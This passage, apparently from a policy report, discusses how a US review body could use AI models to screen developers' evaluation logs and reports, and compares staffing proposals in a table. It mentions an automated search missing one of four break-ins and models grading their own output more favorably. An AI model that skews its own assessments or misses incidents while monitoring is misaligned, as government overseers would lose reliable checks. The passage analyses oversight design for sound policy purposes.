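AI models could do much of the reading. If software scanned 140,000 evaluation runs like Anthropic's and wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would need about 117 hours to clear the 1,400 false alarms at five minutes each. Reading every run at the same pace would take about 11,700 hours. This approach would work only if the software rarely missed an incident, and Anthropic's first search missed one of the four break-ins.

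Models are probably better at this kind of sorting than at judging what they find. IFP says evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. Software can find the relevant pages more easily than it can decide what they show. METR and Redwood Research left much of their analysis at OpenAI to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

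Models also tend to grade their own output more favorably than other work. This could bias a government's assessment if a developer drafts its model report with its own model and the government uses the same model to review it.

Review bodies can limit these risks by giving models tasks whose results a person can check in minutes. For example, a model could list every place where a report departs from the developer's safety framework, or find results that carry no version number. Staff could plant errors to test the model, as they would to test an outside auditor. They should use a different company's model and run it on government computers so that the developer's secrets don't reach a rival. People should still draw the conclusions about risk.

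### What each proposal would allow, and when

The table compares the proposals by the deepest review each would make possible. The staff numbers are based on IFP's costs, and the workloads come from Stein and colleagues' forecast.

| Proposal | What it would add | Deepest review it would allow | Earliest likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems as readers | Faster reading of reports and logs | Document review, and part of a spot check | Early 2027 |
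| Experts for single cases | About ten people for a month | Spot check, or one heavy test | A few months, if already cleared |
| Joint testing with UK AISI | Results from a much larger team | Re-testing, with each body doing part | 2027, under the existing agreement |
| US Tech Force | Planned teams of 30–40 at most large agencies | Spot check | Unclear, after ten hires in six months |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, $20 million | About 44 staff in total | Document review and standard benchmarks for around 20 models a year | Late 2027 |
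| 2027 budget request, $28 million | About 62 staff in total | The same, plus heavy tests on a few models | Late 2027 |
| IFP's equipped CAISI or the Great American AI Act, $84–100 million | About 185–220 staff in total | Re-testing of at least five models a year | 2028 |
| CAISI+ | 80–150 technical staff and secure computers | Re-testing, including tests that need the weights | Mid-2028 or later |

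The dates for the bills hold only if the bills pass within weeks, which looks unlikely, and CAISI can hire at a reasonable pace. UK AISI took nearly two years to reach about 250 people, with better pay and steadier political support than CAISI has had.

The quick options all need permanent staff to choose the outside experts, decide whether a British result applies to the version of the model sold in the United States, and notice when an AI reader has skipped an important log. A team of 25 could probably do this for a handful of models a year, as long as its best people didn't leave.
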